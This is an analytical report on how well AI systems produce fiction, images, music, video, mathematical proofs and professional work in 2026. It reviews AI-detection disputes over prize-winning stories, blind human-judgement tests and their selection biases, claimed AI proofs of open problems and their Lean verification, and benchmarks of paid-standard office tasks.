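According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), readers and a panel of five judges chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries to the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. A judge called the language of one winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, "sublime". The AI-detection program Pangram then rated the story as 100% machine-written. A Pangram scientist also tested the regional winners from every year since 2012 for The Atlantic, according to ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026). The program flagged none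 from before 2025 but three of the five from 2026.

Nazir denied using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that the winners had not used AI. It then named Nazir the overall winner, as Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the winning stories, ended its partnership with the prize. Granta's own tests had been inconclusive, and its publisher said that "perhaps we never will know". A constant rate of false alarms doesn't easily explain the sudden rise in flagged stories, but drafts are more direct evidence of how someone wrote a story than a program's classification of the wording.

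The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation over "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. Pangram had flagged the whole story except for a quotation from another writer's poem. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize cleared Kundizeza in November after interviews and an analysis of his drafts' metadata, the record of when and how someone edited a file. *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated* (Fleming) reports that an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata. Some African writers objected that such accusations mainly targeted non-white authors. The prize now requires AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers.

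The Quebec publisher Boréal cut ties with the novelist Thélyson Orélien in October 2026, saying that document metadata showed he had used AI while writing his debut (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use*). Orélien denies this. He also withdrew from the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize. Even if Boréal is right, he could have used AI for anything from checking a sentence to generating whole chapters.

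In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the US edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British one. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* describes the book as apparently the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use. Pangram's founder estimated that a model had written 78% of the novel. Ballard blamed someone she had hired to edit the original self-published version. Readers had praised the book before suspicion spread, and the British edition had sold 1,800 print copies, according to Futurism's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*.

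Publishers have not treated detector results consistently. Simon & Schuster kept *Daggermouth*, a bestselling dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe, after the detector Pangram flagged it. Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos* quotes the company's objection that detectors produce false positives, and Wolfe denies the allegation. Some established writers use models openly. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that the Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk angered some readers by saying that language models were part of her creative process. Her case shows that a major novelist finds models useful, but she made her reputation long before they existed, so it doesn't show that they can write a major novel.

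## How good are machine-made images, music and video?

People can judge a picture in seconds and a song in minutes, so blind tests of images and music are quicker to run than tests of fiction. Most of these tests ask people to tell machine work from human work, and only a few ask which they prefer. Many human pictures are dull, so a machine-made picture can pass for human work without being good.

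### Pictures

An image model that has learned to remove noise from captioned pictures can make a new picture from pure noise. It removes the noise in steps, guided by the user's text. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same text, so users often generate several and keep the one they like.

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by machines, and asked them which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of 11,123 people. On average, these people were right 60.6% of the time. They mistook 42% of the machine pictures for human work and recognised only 63% of the human ones.

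Most of the readers also named a favourite picture. Machines had made 52% of the pictures and 55.6% of the favourites, so readers liked machine-made and human-made pictures about equally, with a slight lean towards the machine-made ones. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose a machine-made favourite. People were about 22 percentage points more likely to say a human had made a picture if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. A test of whether people can spot machine work may therefore partly measure how much they like it.

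Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* included human work by artists as strong as Gauguin and Basquiat. But the machine pictures were also selected. People who make AI art submitted them, and the organiser left out any with obvious faults such as garbled text or malformed hands. The result therefore shows what skilled users can get from an image model rather than its typical output.

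### The effect of choosing the best picture

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measured how much this kind of selection matters. In 2024 they made more than 3,000 images of people with three image generators and kept 450 that did not look machine-made at first glance. They mixed these with 149 real photographs on a public website. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs, not counting images that almost everyone got right.

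The researchers then reran the prompts for 39 of the images they had kept, at least 11 times each, and put all 482 new images on the website without selecting among them. The hand-picked images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. The gap was widest for the most deceptive images, which visitors had identified only 30% to 50% of the time. Visitors identified new images from the same prompts 31 percentage points more often, so a test using those images would have led to the opposite conclusion about whether people can recognize machine-made images.

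In 18 of the 39 cases, the hand-picked image was harder to identify than even the most convincing of its new versions. In the other 21, about a dozen fresh attempts had produced something at least as good. Suppose that a model makes a convincing picture once in every ten attempts. The chance of getting at least one in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

which is 65% for ten attempts and 96% for thirty. A study that shows only the best of thirty would make this model look almost perfect. Current generators probably fail less often than those of 2024, but selection still flatters any generator that sometimes fails.

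Choosing the best output is fair, since photographers also take hundreds of shots and exhibit one. But these tests therefore measure a person and a machine working together, with the person supplying the judgement.

Viewing time also matters. Kamali and colleagues set time limits at random, and visitors identified 72% of generated images after one second but 82% after twenty. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reports an accuracy of only 54% among 165 people, who took about seven seconds per picture. He deliberately chose difficult cases, using curated images from the generator Midjourney, so his result is weak evidence about typical output.

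### Design to a brief

A designer has to solve a client's problem as well as make an attractive picture. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on this with 403 briefs based on award-winning work, including posters, packaging, book design and illustration. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the briefs, which gave the purpose of each work but left its appearance open. Six image models then made one picture per brief. GPT-6.1 Sol scored each picture and the award winner separately, without being told which was which.

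This comparison reverses the usual selection problem by setting a machine's only attempt against celebrated human work. The table gives the average scores for the 100 posters.

| Quality | Weight | Award winners | ArtArk | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the theme | 20% | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Originality | 30% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Visual organisation | 15% | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
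| Aesthetic expression | 20% | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Finish | 15% | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Overall, out of 100 | | 78.3 | 79.6 | 75.8 |

ArtArk was the only model to beat the award winners on average, both on posters and in the other categories. The study's code is in a repository owned by ArtArk-AI, so the model may be the researchers' own. All six models scored lower than the award winners for originality.

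ArtArk's overall lead on posters is 1.4 points, and visual organisation alone contributes 1.9. The award-winning posters scored worst on this quality, perhaps because some are deliberately experimental and the judge gives tidy layouts higher scores. No designers scored the posters, so the study can't show whether professionals would agree. In *TASTE* (2026), ten professional designers judged machine-made logos, posters and flyers, but they compared the machines only with one another.

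Each entry in *DesignTaste* was also a single still image, but clients often need a layered file in which the headline, logo and photograph are separate objects. With a layered file, a designer can change the date on a concert poster by retyping one line. In a flat image the letters are just pixels, so someone has to repaint that area or ask the model to generate it again, which may change other parts of the image. Some research systems do produce layers, including two that Chen, Li and colleagues mention, COLE and CreatiPoster.

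*Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) covers more of this work, with 49 tasks in layout, typography, animation and vector graphics, which store shapes as editable outlines. It reports persistent failures shared by all three leading model families it tested. *Brief2Design* (2026) reports that clients' requests are often abstract, and designers have to work out what they mean before drawing anything. A polished picture at this stage can make it harder for designers to see alternatives to it.

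### Music

Services such as Suno and Udio turn a written description into a finished track with vocals and lyrics. Music models commonly compress sound into a much shorter code, generate new code to match the description, and convert that code into sound. Some plan the music first. *YuE2* (2026) describes a system that writes a melody and chords before it generates the audio.

In the best-known listening test, the polling firm Ipsos played two machine-made tracks and one human track to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each track was fully machine-made. The test was part of a survey that Ipsos ran for the streaming company Deezer in October 2025. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of participants failed.

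Deezer doesn't define failure. If passing meant getting all three tracks right, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time, so these listeners, who failed 97% of the time, did worse than chance. Their failure rate would fit listeners who judged each track correctly only about 31% of the time, which suggests the examples were misleading, not merely hard to tell apart.

The human track was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Listeners who didn't know the band may have taken its dated sound for a machine's mistake. Deezer also has a stake in the result, because it develops software that detects machine-made music.

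Listeners can judge from a short clip whether a machine produces a convincing voice, plausible instruments and a clean recording, but they need the whole song to judge whether the second verse adds anything to the first, whether the song builds towards its ending and whether anyone would want to hear it again.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played listeners whole songs of 1.5 to 4 minutes. The machine songs were ones that Suno users had posted on Reddit, so users had selected them but the researchers had not. The human songs came from independent artists. Each of the 308 listeners in the final analysis heard four pairs of one machine song and one human song.

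When listeners picked one song in a pair as machine-made, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random, which is statistically no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time when the two songs were very similar, presumably because fewer irrelevant differences distracted them. Accuracy was 75% for similar pairs with lyrics, and many listeners mentioned the vocals when explaining their choices. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years were also more likely to be right.

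These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which people chose both songs, neither, or "cannot say". If those count as wrong, only about 34% of all answers were right. Listeners spent just under three minutes on the average pair, although the two songs together lasted at least three minutes, so many must have answered before hearing both to the end, which makes even this study partly a test of excerpts.

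Fewer studies measure which music people prefer. *TuneJury* (2026) reports that two early versions of Suno won 67% to 69% of their comparisons in listener votes, while human recordings won 59%. But most of the human recordings were by amateurs, so the result doesn't show that listeners would choose Suno over professional musicians.

Newer studies often compare machines only with each other, and some routinely select from several attempts. In one set of comparisons, the YuE2 researchers generated eight songs for each request and submitted one for evaluation, but experts still preferred Suno v6 overall.

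Outside these tests, a machine-made song has competed directly with human ones. DW reports that "Walk My Walk", credited to Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart in November 2025. This shows that a machine can make a hit, but one hit is little evidence of how good the rest of its output is.

### Video

Early video models generated a few key frames and filled in the frames between them. Many newer ones generate the whole clip together in compressed form, which helps keep motion smooth. A user can start from text, from a still image that the model animates, or from existing footage that the model extends beyond the edges of the frame (outpainting).

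Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested all three methods in *Synthetic Realities*. They showed 18 real and 18 generated clips, all silent and 8 to 12 seconds long, to 87 people with no professional video experience. Viewers correctly identified clips as real or generated 60% of the time.

| Type of clip | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage | None | 64% |
| Animated from a still image | LTX Video | 79% |
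| Extended by outpainting | Wan VACE | 49% |
| Generated from text | Veo 3 | 43% |

Viewers took the text-generated clips for real 57% of the time, nearly as often as they did real footage. Each method used a different model, so we can't tell from the table whether animating a still image is harder or LTX Video was weaker. Each method had only six clips, which designers had chosen as the best of several attempts. The real footage came from stock libraries and archives.

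In January 2026, the video company Runway published *The Turing Reel*, a test of its own model, Gen-4.5. It reports that fewer than 10% of about 1,000 people could tell the generated clips from real ones. Each generated clip started from the first frame of a real one, so the real footage had already supplied the subject, lighting and composition.

Drew's *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds* reports that 57.1% of all answers were correct. According to AllMind's *The Turing Reel*, a summary of the study, each person saw 20 five-second clips and had to get at least 15 right to count as able to tell real videos from AI ones. 9.5% of people did, compared with the roughly 2% expected from guessing. If everyone had the same 57.1% chance of getting each clip right, about 8% would reach 15. Runway's headline therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten people saw no difference.

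Other tests produce different figures because they use different clips. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people were right 75.3% of the time on a mix of clips, some with obvious changes of style. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers correctly labelled 60.3% of generated clips but mislabelled 22.8% of real ones as generated. If people grow more suspicious of real footage, their accuracy can fall even if the machines don't improve.

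None of these tests measures which video people would rather watch. Public leaderboards use blind votes to measure this, but they compare AI models only with each other. In the first week of July 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led one of these leaderboards for video with sound, according to TechCentral (2026).

Professionals already use generated footage for some jobs. Sarfraz and colleagues describe museums showing generated re-enactments of historical events. Netflix used a generated shot of a collapsing building in its Argentine series *The Eternaut* (2025), and its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said generating the shot was ten times faster than using conventional effects. The technology suits single shots like this because no character has to look the same in the next scene.

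Generating a minute of high-definition video costs about $9 to $24, according to TechCentral. If a director rejects nine attempts out of ten, a usable minute costs about $90 to $240, not counting the director's time.

### Exact control, revision and consistency

A client may want a picture that matches a detailed request. In June 2022 the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten bet that image models would soon be able to produce such pictures. One of his prompts described a stained-glass library scene in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak. He would win if, for three of five prompts, at least one of ten images per prompt was right in every detail. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen (2024) found that two leading models still failed this test in January of that year. The blogger later claimed victory in *Now I Really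 Won That AI Bet*.

This is real progress, but the bet allowed nine wrong pictures for every right one. That is acceptable when a person can check ten pictures at a glance, but much less so when each attempt is a three-minute song that someone has to listen to.

Users can also control a model with more than words. Kamali and colleagues used software that held a person's pose fixed while other parts of the picture changed, and they regenerated faulty hands and faces separately. Sarfraz and colleagues describe video tools that accept camera instructions, copy a pose from one clip to another or edit a selected part of the frame. These tools narrow the range of results, but someone still has to check that the rest of the picture or clip hasn't changed.

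Revision is a harder test, because a client who dislikes only the colour of a coat in a poster wants that changed and nothing else. The blind tests described here cover only first versions, so a model can do well in them without being able to revise its work. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a real commission because it includes whole projects in design, animation and audio.

Researchers have only begun to measure how well users can control music models. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists one method for testing whether a model's controls produce the changes a user asks for, but researchers have applied it only to a song's key and the grouping of its beats. They have not applied it to other changes a producer may want, such as quieter drums or strings that enter two bars later.

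Consistency becomes harder as a work gets longer. ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* notes that the model's known faults at release included losing track of objects and showing effects before their causes, such as a door opening before anyone touches the handle. A viewer may miss such a fault in a five-second clip, but a film also has to keep faces, clothes and rooms the same from shot to shot.

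If a model gets a character's appearance right in 95% of shots, and each shot is independent of the others, the chance that every shot is right is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, for a 20-shot scene and about 0.6% for a 100-shot sequence. A director can regenerate the faulty shots, but has to find them first, and each replacement has to match the shots on either side.

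## Can models make original discoveries in mathematics and science?

Originality is easier to check in mathematics than in poetry, because a model can't have copied the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. But it is difficult to confirm that a problem was still unsolved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who lists these problems on a website, replied that he had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found answers that other people had already published (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*), which is useful to a researcher but isn't discovery.

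Many mathematics benchmarks use hard questions with known answers. A model that does well on them may still fail at an open problem, where nobody knows which methods will work or even whether the statement is true. Even a model that can solve open problems may be unable to judge which ones are worth solving.

### What a computer check establishes

Many of the claims made in 2026 come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments in full. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, so nobody has to trust the model. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, and to judge whether the result matters.

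Suppose a file claims to prove the famous open conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If its definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number, Lean will accept the proof, but the result is trivial.

### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

Some Erdős problems are curiosities that hardly anyone had tried to solve, while others are central to whole subfields, so the number solved means little by itself. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tests models on 68 of the 652 problems still open on Bloom's website. Bloom picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting to him, and included only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

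GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two of the 68 problems. The four other models tested solved none, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. Epoch AI then gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets, and across all its attempts Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
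|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and doubling extends it indefinitely. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, which would have meant that no other method could keep the largest number much smaller than doubling does.

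Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but all 172 attempts at the problems outside the table failed. Repeated attempts helped with only a few problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

The test also requires models to formalise their proofs, which mathematicians don't normally have to do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled another Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model could therefore find a proof and still run out of money before formalising it.

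Epoch AI accepts a solution only after Comparator, a checker made by Lean's developers, confirms that it proves the exact statement given. The statements come from a library maintained by Google DeepMind or from Epoch's own formalisation, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

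### Smaller gaps between primes

A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, yet pairs such as 11 and 13 or 59 and 61 keep appearing. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that infinitely many pairs differ by 2. If $p_n$ is the $n$th prime, it can be written as

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,(p_{n+1}-p_n) = 2$$

The left-hand side is the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often. Mathematicians can't show that it equals 2, so they try to prove that it is below some larger number. Song and Yue (2026) list the earlier bounds in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*. Yitang Zhang proved the first, 70 million. James Maynard lowered it to 600, the online collaboration Polymath to 246, and Julia Stadlmann to 240 in 2026. OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* claims 186 and credits the proof to GPT-6 Astra.

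The method starts with a list of offsets, such as 0, 2 and 6, and adds each to a number $n$ to give $n$, $n+2$ and $n+6$. If at least two of these are prime for infinitely many values of $n$, then gaps of 6 or less between primes occur infinitely often. The offsets must be chosen so that no prime always divides at least one of the numbers. Offsets 0, 2 and 4 fail this test because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3.

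Nobody can prove this for three offsets, but a longer list gives more chances of finding two primes. It also gives a weaker bound, since the two primes could be at opposite ends of the list. The narrowest usable list of 50 offsets spans 246, one of 49 spans 240, and one of 40 spans 186. Getting a better bound therefore means making the argument work with a shorter list.

To do that, mathematicians give each $n$ a weight that favours values likely to produce primes. If the weighted average number of primes in the list is above 1, some $n$ must produce at least two. The choice of weights is limited by how evenly mathematicians can prove primes are spread among the remainders after division. Astra's proof combines results of this kind from Polymath and Stadlmann with new conditions on how the divisors break into factors. These conditions allow a wider choice of weights, so 40 offsets are enough.

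Others were working on the same bound. Song and Yue claim 236, and Charton, Hong and colleagues, in *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, claim 212, also by building on Stadlmann's work. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026) claims a slightly lower bound than OpenAI's manuscript, with a proof that Astra produced when prompted by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues, covers an earlier theorem, so it does not verify 186 or 182. Both are best treated as claims until specialists have checked the manuscripts.

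### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute asked whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a system built on an unreleased model had found such a breakdown. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks. A smooth outside force pushes the fluid, as one version of the official problem allows.

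The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff guided the work by choosing the problem and assigning different versions of it to different groups. When some agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, staff moved others onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also passed useful ideas between groups.

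Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* attributes the general approach to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's software. Buckmaster said OpenAI began only after hearing about their work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes him on whether their sessions were used to train the model: "I asked again, about training, and I did not get an answer."

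OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted the effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't exclude the possibility, it says, that its models benefited from data on the pair's sessions with its software, stripped of identifying details. The rumour alone may have helped, because a research group will spend far more on a problem it believes someone has just solved.

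The Lean check is good evidence that the result is correct. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper do not contain the same proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs. The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it awards its prize, which OpenAI says it won't claim.

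On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper claiming a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most of the published results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists as exceptions a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture and a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited. OpenAI published only what it judged significant, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't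 give the model's success rate.

The release included claims about famous problems, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

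OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. The other 58% or so depend on human readers to check them, which may be difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection and could not make sense of the solution. He said it "would have gone straight into the bin" if it had reached him as a journal editor.

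The number of manuscripts therefore overstates what mathematicians have learned so far. Still, three withdrawals are not a good reason to dismiss the collection, since human authors make sign errors too.

### Yang–Mills and the Riemann Hypothesis

Later in October OpenAI said its model had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open. On 10 November five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said they were satisfied that the Lean proof addressed the right question. They had also seen the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. They "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

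Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If this is true, mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many primes there are below any given number. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper.

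This proof has had the most thorough outside check of any described here. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the following day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted in advance, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. Rubinstein ran his own checks on university computers and found no errors or hidden assumptions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

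A proof can show that the hypothesis is true without making clear why. Michael Rubinstein's readable guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, not all of which he has mastered, he admits.

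### Research ideas and laboratory science

People chose the problem in each case. Erdős posed his decades ago, the Clay Institute published its list in 2000, and OpenAI selected the 4,000. The results show that models can solve problems, but they don't show that models can decide what to work on.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose research projects on set topics. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the model, scored its ideas higher for novelty, at 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8 for the researchers', and slightly lower for feasibility. But only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

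In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned human and model ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. When experts reviewed the papers blind, scores had fallen significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's early lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

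An idea can evidently sound novel because nobody has yet found what is wrong with it. This remains a reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas, though the size of the gap may have changed, since the model dates from 2024 and the ideas all came from one field.

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, and credit is harder to trace. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude. In that case Claude would not have made the discovery alone, and how much it contributed would depend on what the findings were. If they included the main conclusion, Claude added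 little, but if they were observations that nobody had yet explained, its explanation could still be new.

### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

In Boden's terms, the prime-gap proof is mostly combinational, because it joins existing estimates in a new way. The disproof of Erdős's problem 1 is exploratory, because the sets Astra found were already possible under the usual rules of arithmetic. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thought the field lacked labour more than a new idea. He told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

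Frey and Osborne expected machines to recombine existing ideas and people to make the conceptual leaps. These results are compatible with that division of work, but they make it much less reassuring, because recombining and extending known methods was enough to solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

The Riemann proof is the most likely candidate for a change in the rules. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him, but adds that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Mathematicians may soon be able to compare it with a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote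 without AI, which they are still checking. If his proof is correct, they will be able to see whether Claude's proof contains ideas that a person working alone did not need.

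## How much professional work can systems do to a paid standard?

Clients have to judge a legal memo or an architect's drawings themselves, because a computer can't check such work line by line as it can a proof. Four benchmarks are designed to measure how often machines' work would meet a professional standard. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. In June, the best model on the newer AA-Briefcase met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

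### Where the tasks come from

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in each. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the 1,320 tasks on their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours.

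Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of these tasks, a one-page stage plan for a touring band of five. The plan has to show every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The speakers have to run counterclockwise from stage right, with the drummer's at the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The task has many details, but the request contains nearly everything the technician needs to know.

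Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents for Mercor, which also sells expert-written training material to AI developers. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports that these professionals spent five to ten days building each of 33 simulated projects, then wrote tasks that use the projects' files. One task is to calculate the present value of payouts to shareholders if a company converts into a real-estate investment trust. Another is to determine whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law.

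Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that these tasks take an expert about two hours and that roughly 90% need only a written answer. The folders also contain duplicates, half-finished work and files about unrelated clients, so an agent has to find the relevant material first. The reviewers used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how much less like ordinary office work this made them.

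For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought work that freelancers had already done. They began with Upwork's 64 categories and left out those they could not test fairly, such as local photography, which needs someone on site, and search-engine optimisation, which takes months to show results. Judges also had to be able to inspect the work in a web browser, which ruled out back-end programming and favoured pictures, video, sound and 3D models. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work, and cut 550 projects to 240 in 23 categories. On average, the original work took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half the projects cost $200 or less.

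AA-Briefcase simulates four office projects, each lasting several weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), people from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing the 91 tasks. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of the sources contradict each other. Each deliverable gets a pass or fail on every item of a rubric. It is also compared with another model's submission on the quality of the analysis and the presentation.

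### The scores since 2025

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | February 2026 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (January 2026) | 30% | 68.6% on a revised version (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 4% | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% (June 2026) | Not yet published | No comparable figure |

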